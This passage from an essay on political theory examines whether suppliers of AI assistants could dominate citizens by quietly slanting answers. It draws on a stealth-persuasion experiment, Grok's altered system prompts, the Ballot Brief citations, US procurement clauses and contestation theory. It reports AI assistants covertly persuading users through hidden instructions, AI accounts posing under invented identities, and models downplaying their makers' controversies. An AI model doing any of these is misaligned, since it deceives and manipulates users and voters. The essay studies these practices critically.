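In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with a model that was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens without that arrangement. They built an assistant with web search, voice and the other features people expect, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 of these voters entered the experiment.

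For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week with the assistant, on any subject they liked. A group of 1,422 participants used a version with a hidden instruction about universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. If a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, the assistant was to slip in a sentence or two against the participant's own view of UBI, at most once per conversation. The others used the assistant without this instruction, and at the end 632 of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

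Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD) towards the side the assistant argued for. One overt conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one survey question as a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment. The overt conversation shifted that vote by 21 percentage points, and stealth persuasion shifted it by 1. The confidence interval for the stealth effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on votes could be zero. The stealth effect was barely statistically significant on the more sensitive three-question scale.

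One reason for the small effect is that the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up UBI, and mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks only a third of the participants had encountered the subject, so the researchers added suggested conversation topics and an economics news story to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% of participants never encountered it.

Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, though. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who had a persuasive conversation because of the hidden instruction was still only 0.068 SD. Participants who had more than twice as many of these conversations as others didn't shift their views any further. The remarks were also short. The sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. This fits the earlier finding that models persuade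 people mainly by giving them a lot of information.

The wealth-tax assistant, by contrast, slants its answers to people who ask about the tax. A smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran before their main experiment is a better guide to this case. They paid participants to discuss social media with their assistant, which presented it favourably to some and gave others a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. That is about five times the stealth effect and half the overt one, although the topics differed. If people do ask about a topic, slanted answers may therefore influence them much more than asides would.

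How often users raise politics depends on what counts as politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American users' conversations with its assistant Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation, but about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At those rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would talk about an election once every 20 weeks, and about some political or social question roughly every two weeks. Users vary a great deal, and those who raise politics tend to be the most politically engaged, whose views are usually the hardest to change.

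Participants with the stealth version were slightly more likely to say that the assistant felt biased or was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but they didn't use it any less during the eight weeks.

The experiment could overstate or understate a supplier's influence. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have fixed views on it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about money and work, so they expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a major election. On the other hand, they kept the instruction mild to avoid suspicion, and they didn't use post-training or slanted search results, though a supplier could use both. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, which may have put them on guard.

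### Why large effects are hard to find outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, somebody would have noticed by now. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts before the November 2026 midterms. About 90% of this came from Republicans, who did badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. When one campaign sent voters text messages from a chatbot, only 1.7% replied. Foreign governments have done no better. None of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations attracted much engagement from real people.

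Tadepalli attributes this to people in experiments having already agreed to pay attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that getting attention is harder than being persuasive. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful for a campaign, but it doesn't make persuasion almost free.

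However, election results are a poor way to detect this. Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, so a one-point shift would go unnoticed. Most of the money also went on adverts, and people can't ask an advert questions or argue with it.

More importantly, campaigns and foreign agents have to reach people who didn't ask to hear from them, while the users of a popular assistant start the conversation themselves. The lack of observed effects is therefore good evidence that AI hasn't given campaigns an irresistible means of persuasion, but weak evidence about what an assistant's supplier could do with its own users. Tadepalli sets aside a related case, in which an AI runs a platform and manipulates its recommendations.

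Others reply that the experiments may underestimate AI. Linch notes that published research lags behind the newest models and that laboratory tests may not show a model's full ability. OpenAI had people rate GPT-4o's written arguments against posts from a Reddit forum where users try to change one another's minds, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum itself, they did better than 98% of users. But the accounts invented identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so their success is weak evidence about truthful persuasion. Linch gives the lack of visible real-world effects more weight than the experiments, and places current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense.

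Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI could soon persuade better than the best humans. Premise 1 doesn't depend on this, because an assistant that argued no better than a competent canvasser could still change many people's minds if millions brought it their questions.

Persuasion may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces an interview with two Clemson University researchers who tracked fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. Russian operations of this kind now mostly try to change what people talk about, rather than what they believe. An assistant that said only true things could do something similar by bringing up some subjects more often than others. A survey asking people whether they support a policy would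 miss this effect.

### What these effects could mean in a vote

Suppose ten million people are about to vote on a proposal, and four million of them use the same assistant. The figures from Velez and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the assistant's controller might influence the vote.

| What the controller does | Votes moved |
|---|---|
| Stealth persuasion of all 4 million users, with a 1 pp effect | 40,000 |
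| The same, at the ends of the confidence interval (−1.6 and 3.7 pp) | −64,000 to 148,000 |
| Overt persuasion of the 5% of users (200,000) who discuss the proposal, with a 21 pp effect | 42,000 |
| The same, if only 14% of the effect lasts until the vote | About 5,900 |

The first and third rows are almost the same because a weak effect on everyone can change as many votes as a strong effect on a few people. If 40,000 people switch from no to yes, the gap between the two sides changes by 80,000 votes, or 0.8% of all votes cast. Only a few results are that close.

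Several assumptions make these numbers too high. In the experiment, the assistant argued against each participant's existing view, whereas a real controller would push everyone the same way and gain nothing from users who already agreed. If half the users already agreed, 40,000 would become 20,000 and 42,000 would become 21,000. The 5% is invented for the example, and even Pew's figure of 8% for election use covers every chatbot and every kind of question. The 1 pp and 21 pp figures concern a little-discussed policy. An election between two well-known candidates would probably produce smaller shifts, and voters would also hear from both campaigns.

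The last row depends heavily on timing. The 14% comes from British participants, most of whom had had their conversations ten months earlier, on different issues and with a different measure of opinion. If users discussed the proposal about a month before the vote, perhaps a third of the effect, or 14,000 votes, would remain. If they discussed it on the way to the polling station, most of the 42,000 votes might remain.

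None of these figures comes from a model that had to tell the truth. If requiring truthfulness preserved 64% of the overt conversations' effect, as it did when GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, 42,000 votes would fall to about 27,000. The loss might be smaller, since there are many more true points to make against a basic income than for the chemtrail conspiracy theory.

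## Who controls what a model argues, and what restrains them

A controller that could move tens of thousands of votes would not dominate anyone if courts, customers or rivals reliably stopped it from trying. Premise 3 is that nobody reliably stops controllers, so they can use their power at will and with impunity. Several parties can influence the same answer, and the premise fits some of them much better than others.

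### Who can change what

| Controller | What it can change | Who would notice | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Training texts, post-training, search, memory, and the system prompt in its own app | Mostly its own staff | Lawmakers and courts, within limits |
| A business that builds on the model | Its own system prompt and some of the sources | Its staff, and the supplier if it looks | The supplier |
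| A campaign that pays for persuasion | What its chatbot argues and whom it contacts | The voters it contacts, if it says who it is | The supplier, unless the model is open-weight |
| A government | What suppliers must do to win contracts or avoid penalties | Anyone, if it publishes its demands | Courts and voters |
| Someone who writes pages for chatbots to cite | The material that a search brings back | Anyone who reads the page, though few know how often chatbots use it | The supplier |

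The supplier appears three times in the last column. A business or a campaign can make a model argue its case only while the supplier allows it, and a website can feed text to a chatbot only while the supplier's search finds the site. Open-weight models are the exception, because a supplier can't recall a model that a campaign already runs on its own computers.

The people in the bottom row barely count as controllers, since they can offer material but can't decide what a model does with it. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit district board. Chatbots seemed to give confused answers when people asked about the race. The candidate arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election reference site, so that it would list the race. This helped voters and his opponents too. But political consultants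 now offer similar help to candidates who only want to improve how chatbots describe them.

### Two routes to concentrated power

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could strengthen people who are already powerful. In the first, power goes to whoever can most easily obtain and use the best systems. These are probably large companies, well-funded campaigns and states, which already spend heavily on influencing people. Since the models beat expert persuaders as well as amateurs, these organisations could use them to replace their professional persuaders in text conversations, rather than just to assist them.

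Suppose a city is voting on rent control. The landlords' association pays for the strongest model and runs it day and night, while the tenants' group uses a free one. The landlords will probably change more minds, but their advantage may come more from reach than from skill, since small open-weight models can also persuade well. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help grassroots groups too. Aytac's reasoning about wealthy citizens implies that having more influence than someone else is unfair but isn't domination.

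The second route stays open even if everyone has the same access. Suppose landlords and tenants pay the same price for the same model. It writes the landlords a vivid case against rent control but gives the tenants a balanced overview that describes the subject as contested. The supplier has tilted the vote by deciding which positions its model will argue, and it can do this without refusing any request. Models lost much of their persuasive advantage when the researchers made them write short, slow replies, so a supplier could also handicap the tenants by giving them shorter answers with fewer facts.

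This is closer to domination because landlords and tenants both depend on a decision the supplier can reverse whenever it likes. Giving more people access would narrow the gap between landlords and tenants, but make both more dependent on the supplier.

Some obstacles could slow either route. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that identity checks keep automated accounts off messaging platforms, and that people may dismiss arguments they recognise as machine-written. So far, though, labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. Identity checks would also do little to hinder a supplier, because its users open the app themselves.

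### Rival elites and cheaper persuasion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study what political elites would do if persuasion became cheaper. It finds that competition between persuaders protects the public less than one might hope, even though each side can answer the other.

In this formal model, a ruling elite wants one of two policies in each period and needs the support of at least half the public to enact it. The policy it wants can change with circumstances. The elite can move public support in either direction, at a cost that rises faster than the size of the move. It may be benevolent or selfish, and its method of persuasion is unspecified.

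For example, suppose the elite values getting its way at 1, and moving a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². The elite will then pay to move opinion by up to 20 percentage points, since 25 × 0.2² = 1. Now suppose the elite opposes the wealth tax and 30% of people support it. Most people already agree with the elite, so it wins this year without paying to move opinion. But there is an even chance that it will want the tax next year, perhaps because it needs the revenue. Raising support from 30% to 50% would then cost as much as winning is worth.

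The elite opposes the tax now, but it does better by raising support for it to about 37%, which costs 0.11. If it changes its mind next year, raising support by the remaining 13 points will cost 0.44, leaving a gain of 0.56. The elite has an even chance of changing its mind, so the expected gain is 0.28, more than the 0.11 it spends now.

Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull". An elite without rivals never moves opinion away from an even split, because an evenly divided public costs the least to tip either way. "Polarization" here means how evenly opinion divides, not how much the two sides dislike each other. Cheaper persuasion strengthens the pull. If only 10% supported the tax, the elite in the example would leave opinion alone. If persuasion cost a quarter as much, the elite could afford to move opinion by up to 40 points instead of 20, and would raise support from 10% to about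 23%.

A ruling elite that faces a rival has a reason to make public opinion harder to reverse. Suppose two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies, and that support for the tax is at 40%. If the ruling elite opposes the tax and leaves support there, its rival can get the policy it wants next year at little cost. So the ruling elite spends 0.25 to push support down to 30%, where overturning the majority would cost the rival as much as winning is worth. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". The policy then stays the same next year, and it has an even chance of being the one the first elite wants, which is worth 0.5.

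If persuasion cost a quarter as much, the lock would have to be at 10% support. Moving support there would cost 0.56, more than the lock is worth, so the elite would leave it at 40%. Kunievsky also simulated long contests and found that when persuasion costs are low, opinion converges on an even split because neither elite can deter the other.

The model's citizens never resist, ignore a message or learn to distrust the sender, so it can't predict how much real elites would shift opinion. It also counts schooling, rewards and misinformation as ways of shifting opinion, so none of its results depends on truthfulness. It does show that rivals can limit each other without either being accountable to citizens. Both elites pay the same price for persuasion, and no supplier can raise that price for one of them, so the model leaves out the second of the two routes above.

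### Grok's instructions

The South Africa episode began with a change to the system prompt of one product, Grok's account on the social network X. xAI said that someone made the change without authorisation on 14 May 2025, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. People who asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball received remarks about "white genocide". The company said the change broke its internal policies, and it promised to publish Grok's prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

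An enforced rule of accuracy would have stopped Grok from falsely claiming that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide, but Grok could still have mentioned real murders of white farmers whenever someone asked about baseball. People noticed the change to Grok within hours because the remarks were irrelevant to their questions. An edit that affected only answers about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

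An earlier incident is a better example of accurate persuasion. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it. A model can follow such an instruction without saying anything false. Users discovered it because they could get Grok to reveal its instructions, which many assistants are designed not to do.

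### The Ballot Brief

Before the 2026 midterms, Ben Torres Ezrick, a former executive at Google, Zoom and the video platform Rumble, used teams of AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates. He published them on The Ballot Brief, a site that describes itself as nonpartisan, and hoped both people and chatbots would read it. For the Washington Post article *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, Duncan and Schaul (2026) asked chatbots from six companies to write a voter guide for an address in each of about 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

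The site contained many mistakes. It credited a senator with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. It also merged two Californian candidates named Robert Garcia into one person. In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Werdmuller (2026) was concerned about Ezrick's time at Rumble, which Werdmuller calls far-right. However, the errors the Post found look like the result of careless automation rather than an attempt to help one party.

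A rule requiring accuracy would have removed those errors, but one man would still have decided which issues and quotations represented thousands of candidates, in answers read mostly by people who had never heard of him. Better sources were sometimes missing by accident. Ballotpedia, which relies on about 90 people, had been blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings.

Ezrick's influence was also fragile. After the Post shared its results with OpenAI, ChatGPT cited his site in only 4% of answers in a second round of tests. Anthropic's Claude had at first relied on established non-profit guides, but by the second round it was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief. Anthropic didn't explain why. Neither shift required the consent of Ezrick or any voter, so the case is better evidence of the suppliers' power than of his.

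### What the US government demands

In July 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order on the political content of language models that federal agencies buy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the order requires these models to be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That exception is sensible, because people can allow for a slant they know about. But the order's example of an ideological dogma is DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), a cause that the president's opponents tend to support, so the neutrality rule itself leans towards one side.

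The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies instructions for carrying out the order. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the memo as in force since March 2026 and due to expire in December 2027. Vendors must measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

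Suppliers including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It no longer bans partisan or ideological judgements, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the next day, the Pentagon issued contract templates for enforcing the original principles in its own purchases and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory.

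The GSA clause also lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. The government may suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary from the law firm Wiley Rein, the clause overrides any conflicting contractor policy. A supplier's published rules therefore do not apply where they conflict with the clause.

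The clause covers only what the government buys, but a supplier that doesn't want to maintain two versions of a model might change the one that everybody uses. The government may stop using a product, as any customer may, but it also makes the law. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, Trump called it a "radical left, woke" company and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon listed it as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said that he no longer saw it as a threat. The dispute concerned military uses rather than answers to voters, but other suppliers could still learn from it what might happen if they displease the president.

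A supplier could keep the government happy without making a false statement, by making some true points more prominent and leaving others out. Federal contracts check suppliers' power partly by giving the executive branch some of the same power. In republican terms, this reduces the danger of private domination but increases the danger of public domination.

### Users leaving

A restraint can take away the controller's power, as a court order does, or make misusing that power expensive. Only the first kind meets Pettit's later demand for external checks, but the second can still deter a controller that cares about money.

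The risk of losing customers can restrain a supplier. If Maria decides that her assistant is slanted, she can switch to another within minutes, though she loses whatever it remembered about her. A supplier that lost millions of users this way would have good reason to stop slanting its assistant. But people leave over things they notice, and in the UBI experiment the secret slant didn't make participants use their assistant any less.

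The threat that users will leave does not always encourage balance either. An assistant that flatters its users' existing views may keep them longer than a fair one would, and competition then rewards slant. Users who switch may also find the same material in the new assistant, as someone who left ChatGPT for Claude to avoid the Ballot Brief would have. And when Maria leaves, she protects only herself, because the assistant still talks to her neighbours, whose votes affect her taxes as much as her own does.

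### Staff, the press and the courts

A company's employees can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. This works best when creating a slant requires many people, as when a company rewrites the instructions for hundreds of human raters. Changing a system prompt may take only one person, and an instruction like "begin with the effects on investment" doesn't look like misconduct to whoever types it. Employees can also misuse this power themselves, as xAI suggested when it blamed unauthorised changes for both Grok incidents. Because the company can dismiss employees, their resistance depends on their conscience and on how easily they could find another job.

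Journalists have had more visible success. Besides the fall in ChatGPT's citations, Schaul and Duncan (2026) report in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that Amazon paused Alexa's ability to produce voter guides after the Post contacted the company. In their tests, chatbots had failed to give a congressional district for 48% of addresses, and 22% of the guides that named one got it wrong. Reporters can check a district against an official map, but they have no comparable reference for the considerations for and against a wealth tax.

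Journalists can detect some slant, however. The Taiwanese report also describes a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time, gave both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only the right-leaning side. Tests like these can reveal a broad tilt, but not whether anyone intended it. They would probably miss a change confined to arguments about one tax in the week before a vote.

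Bad publicity also leaves the company to decide whether to respond. OpenAI and Amazon did, but another company might not. OpenAI and Perplexity are also partners of the Post, and Amazon's executive chairman owns it. Schaul and Duncan disclose these ties, and the Post criticised the companies anyway, but a smaller paper that relied on an AI company's money might hesitate to do so.

Unlike newspapers, courts can bind a controller. But defamation requires a false statement, and Maria would struggle to show what loss an omission from an answer about tax had caused her. The federal government has given itself better protection, including a right to be told about bias that has no equivalent for ordinary users. Will reports that contractors must tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs.

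### Companies' own rules

Suppliers have published rules that require more than accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, when they discuss suppliers' power to decide what models argue. Under the Model Spec, assistants must not steer users in pursuit of their own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. The wealth-tax assistant would break this rule. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for balanced information on political questions and discourages unsolicited political opinions. Businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults within limits. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can spot changes to the prompts but not to post-training or search.

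Chatbots don't always follow such rules. The Princeton researchers found hardly any outright voting recommendations, but McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on the eve of the midterms that chatbots were recommending candidates. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced partnerships to supply reliable voting information, but their chatbots still made significant errors in the Post's tests.

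Written rules help critics, who can cite them and ask a company why it departed from them. Such rules deserve the modest credit that Pettit once gave a master's code of honour. But they don't satisfy Lovett's rules account, because OpenAI writes the Model Spec, interprets it, and judges whether its models comply. OpenAI can also change the Model Spec, whereas the landlord in the valley could no longer change her rulebook.

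Premise 3 is therefore weakest for website authors and for businesses that build on someone else's model, because the supplier can stop them. It also overstates what a supplier can do with falsehoods, which the press can expose and courts can sometimes punish. It is strongest for a supplier that slants its model's answers slightly, keeps them accurate and tells few of its staff. Users, journalists and judges could catch such a supplier, but they would first need some reason to look.

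## What it would take for citizens to contest a model's influence

A supplier that slants its answers slightly without saying anything false is hard to catch, and someone who does catch it may have nowhere to take the complaint. Republicans hold that people are free under a power only if they can challenge it effectively. If citizens could effectively challenge a supplier, it would no longer hold its power with impunity, and premise 3 would fail.

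### Citizens as editors

Pettit worked out the idea of contestation for governments. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), he explains that a democracy can go wrong by overlooking a policy the public has good reason to want, or by adopting one that serves only a faction. Elections help with the first mistake because parties compete to propose policies. They help less with the second because a majority can vote for its own interests and insiders can hide what they are doing. Citizens therefore also need ways to contest decisions, such as courts, tribunals, ombudsmen, opposition parties and protest.

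Pettit compares voters to authors, and citizens who contest decisions to newspaper editors. An editor controls articles in three ways. The editor can reject or rewrite them, writers avoid what they expect the editor to reject, and even an unchanged article appears only because the editor allowed it. Citizens can control a government in the same three ways, so they don't have to complain constantly to be free. Being able to object protects them even when they don't do it, much as a controller who could tilt a fair assistant threatens them even without tilting it.

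Aytac extends this to the companies that run social networks. If citizens challenge their government mostly in discussions that a company governs, their check on the government depends partly on the company. Aytac doesn't think ordinary regulation solves this. Laws against hate speech use broad terms that companies then interpret, and heavy penalties encourage them to remove more than the law requires. Facebook's Oversight Board can reverse the company's decisions about posts, but it depends on the goodwill of executives, whereas Pettit requires the opportunity to challenge to be unconditional. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) credits the board with improving transparency, but finds that its reliance on the company can limit its independence, its access to data and the follow-up on its decisions.

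Pettit lists three things that people need before they can contest a decision by argument: a stock of reasons that everyone accepts as relevant, openness about what the decision-maker is doing and why, and an impartial forum that the different sides trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the opportunity must be equally open to everyone. For an AI assistant, these requirements come to roughly five conditions:

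- People can learn that the influence occurs.
- There is a standard to judge it by.
- A body independent of the controller hears the challenge. It can see the relevant records, and the controller can't choose which cases it takes.
- Its decision binds the controller.
- Challenging is affordable, which means simple forms, plain language and help for people who need it.

A procedure that lacks even one of these may be useless, because even a court with full powers cannot correct a slant that nobody has noticed.

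### Three points against for every one in favour

Suppose a city will vote in two months on whether to limit rent increases. Priya, who rents a flat there, asks an assistant about the proposal. It replies that rent control has reduced the supply of rented homes in some cities, that some landlords respond by spending less on repairs, and that well-off tenants can benefit as much as poor ones. It adds that a limit would protect tenants from sudden increases. All four statements are true. Across many thousands of conversations, the assistant gives three points against rent control for every one in favour.

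An individual right of reply, like the one some countries give people whom a newspaper has misrepresented, wouldn't help Priya. She has no false sentence to correct, and she can't detect a pattern from one answer. If an even-handed assistant tossed a coin to decide which side each of its four points would support, 4 of the 16 equally likely results would have exactly three points against, so a quarter of its answers would look like Priya's. In 100 answers, it would make about 200 points against out of 400, and the total would fall between 180 and 220 about 95% of the time. It would almost never reach 300, the total if every answer looked like Priya's, so a lean that strong would be obvious in 100 answers.

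Even a successful complaint would achieve little. The supplier could send Priya two more points in favour, and everyone else would still get the original answer. Many users who dislike rent control would see no reason to complain. Some tenants with the most to lose may never have used the assistant, yet their rents depend on how its users vote. Aytac suggests that a social network's users, rather than all citizens, might be the right group to control it, since anyone who wants a say can sign up. That works less well here, because tenants shouldn't have to become a company's customers before they can object to its influence on their neighbours.

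A tenants' association could do better by asking 100 members to put the same question to the model and comparing the answers. Researchers have already detected subtler patterns by comparing many answers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how favourably different companies' models treated news stories about each company, and found that some models played down their own makers' controversies.

The association would then need a body to hear its evidence. That body would have to see the assistant's instructions to find out whether anyone had ordered the slant. It would also need the power to order a change for every user before the vote, perhaps through a temporary order while it considered the case. The landlords' association would need the same rights in case the next version favored tenants. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also argues that serious objections should require an answer, and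 that a public record should list each appeal, its result and any resulting rule change. A tenants' group in another city could then see from the record that a similar appeal had already succeeded.

Most political questions don't have two organised groups ready to pay for this. In *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025), a seminar handout, Pettit notes that citizens can contest decisions at arm's length, through independent campaign groups, inspectorates or citizens' assemblies. A public inspectorate could check answers on hundreds of topics at little cost to any individual. Citizens would also need a way to challenge the inspectorate if it ignored a complaint.

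The threat of a challenge could also make the assistant less useful. The easiest way for the supplier to end the three-to-one ratio is to have the assistant stop discussing rent control, just as platforms remove lawful posts to avoid penalties. Priya would then get no answer at all, so the body hearing complaints would have to let people challenge refusals to discuss a subject too.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examined real challenges to AI systems. Success depended partly on whether people could point to a tangible harm and trace it to someone, whether they formed coalitions, whether the institution had an alternative to the disputed system, and whether anyone could enforce a decision. The first condition is hard to meet for truthful slant, because nobody can identify the voters it swayed. Gains were often partial or reversible. A supplier could obey an order about rent control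 and then slant its answers about parking the following month. Hamilton points out that citizens of any one country have trouble holding multinational technology companies to account, so a city might struggle to enforce such an order.

Hamilton suggests, among other things, giving users more control over the algorithms they use. Priya might, for example, switch on a setting that gives both sides equal space. But she would first need to suspect a problem, and her neighbours would still get the slanted answers. Aytac worries that if everybody chose their own algorithm, citizens would also share less common knowledge of public affairs, which they need to act together. Aytac therefore prefers collective control that leaves room for disagreement.

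### What a supplier owes the public

The tenants' association can hardly argue that an instruction was unfair if the supplier won't say what it was. The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that suppliers owe the public this information. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's options, prospects or attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Whoever holds such power must justify what they use it for, how they use it, and what gives them the right to use it. A supplier whose assistant gave excellent advice might meet the first requirement and fail the other two.

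Lazar argues that power isn't legitimate unless the public can check whether those who exercise it are authorised to do so. Suppose a town chooses 100 litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record of their names. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up rubbish that you didn't drop. You can't tell this constable from an impostor, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables authority over you.

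Lazar thinks powerful bodies owe explanations mainly to the political community, not, as people usually assume, to the person a decision affects. He also thinks they should explain the system as a whole when each decision matters little but the total matters a lot. The supplier would then have to tell the city which rules shape the assistant's answers about housing, who wrote them and on what authority, and whether the assistant treats similar questions alike. It wouldn't have to tell Priya why the assistant mentioned repairs.

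It could do this without explaining how billions of parameters produce a sentence. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system wrongly told thousands of people that they owed the government money. The public mainly needed to know that the system averaged people's incomes, which it should not have done. If nobody ordered the slant on rent control, the supplier might explain that it came from the training texts. But once the supplier knew about the slant, leaving it in place would be a decision the supplier had to justify.

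Suppliers could object that campaigners would exploit any published rules, for example by writing web pages to suit the assistant's search settings. Lazar proposes explaining such rules in confidence to the public's representatives. Suppliers could also say that users accepted their terms of service. Lazar replies that consent counts for little when people have no reasonable alternative, and that nobody can consent on behalf of others who are harmed. The second point is stronger here, because users can switch assistants fairly easily, but a tenant who has never opened the app hasn't agreed to its terms.

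It is less clear that a supplier exercises the kind of power that Lazar's strict requirements cover. They apply to those who govern, meaning those who settle and enforce the norms by which an institution works, and Lazar includes companies that determine people's "information diet". But a newspaper editor also affects what people read, and few would say she owes the city her reasons for choosing the front page. Lazar allows looser requirements when the stakes are lower, so the duty presumably grows with the number of voters who rely on one assistant. A small supplier with a well-known political line might owe the public very little.

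Lazar rejects the republican idea of freedom and bases the argument on protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it, together with equality and collective self-government. Someone who agrees with Carter and Kramer that only the probability of interference matters could therefore still demand an explanation.

### Whether citizens or experts should set the standard

Even when the association has an explanation of which rule the supplier followed, somebody still has to decide which rule the supplier should have followed. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare two ways of deciding what values a model should have: asking experts on such questions, or asking the people the model affects.

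Experts have an advantage on technical matters. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which favours collective control, accepts that it is hard to find out what non-experts want when a decision is technically complex. It also accepts that a democratic process may not produce good outcomes, but argues that people can't have meaningful control without such a process.

One argument for asking the public is that large groups can be wiser than their members. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Real voters also influence one another, and they would be even less independent if half of them had asked the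 same assistant. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem could also support asking a group of experts. They also point out that it assumes there is a right answer, which is a problem for people who favour democracy precisely because they are unsure that there is one.

Another argument is that experts would be imposing their values on everyone else. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user. They think this coerces the user only if it's hard to buy meat another way, just as a vegan supermarket coerces nobody who can shop elsewhere. If people could always choose among assistants with different values, it might matter less who set those values. This is convincing for refusals, which people notice, but Priya has no reason to look for another assistant if she doesn't know that hers is slanted.

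Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can write a usable standard. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for a model's constitution, then trained a model on the result. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that the public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility than Anthropic's own. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the public's model performed as well as the company's or better. But the participants were advising Anthropic at its invitation and could not make it adopt their version. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* concludes that a company's care in writing principles can't replace democratic authorisation. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that states backing their own models should repeatedly draft, test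 and revise a constitution with the public. That would give the public a more official role, but it would also make the state a controller.

"Impartiality" alone wouldn't settle the rent-control case, since the supplier could say that three to one is impartial because it reflects the evidence. Steingrüber and Baum worry that people who disagree deeply may agree only on principles too thin to decide anything. They suggest combining the two approaches. Tenants and landlords could list the considerations that matter to them, and economists could check the facts and add anything missing. But economists can't determine how much a tenant's security should count against the rent a newcomer pays, so people would have to vote on that.

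Voting on each question separately can produce a standard that makes no sense. Pettit shows this with an abstract example, which works for a three-member panel:

| Panel member | Are economists divided on rent control? | If economists are divided, should both sides get equal space? | Should both sides of rent control get equal space? |
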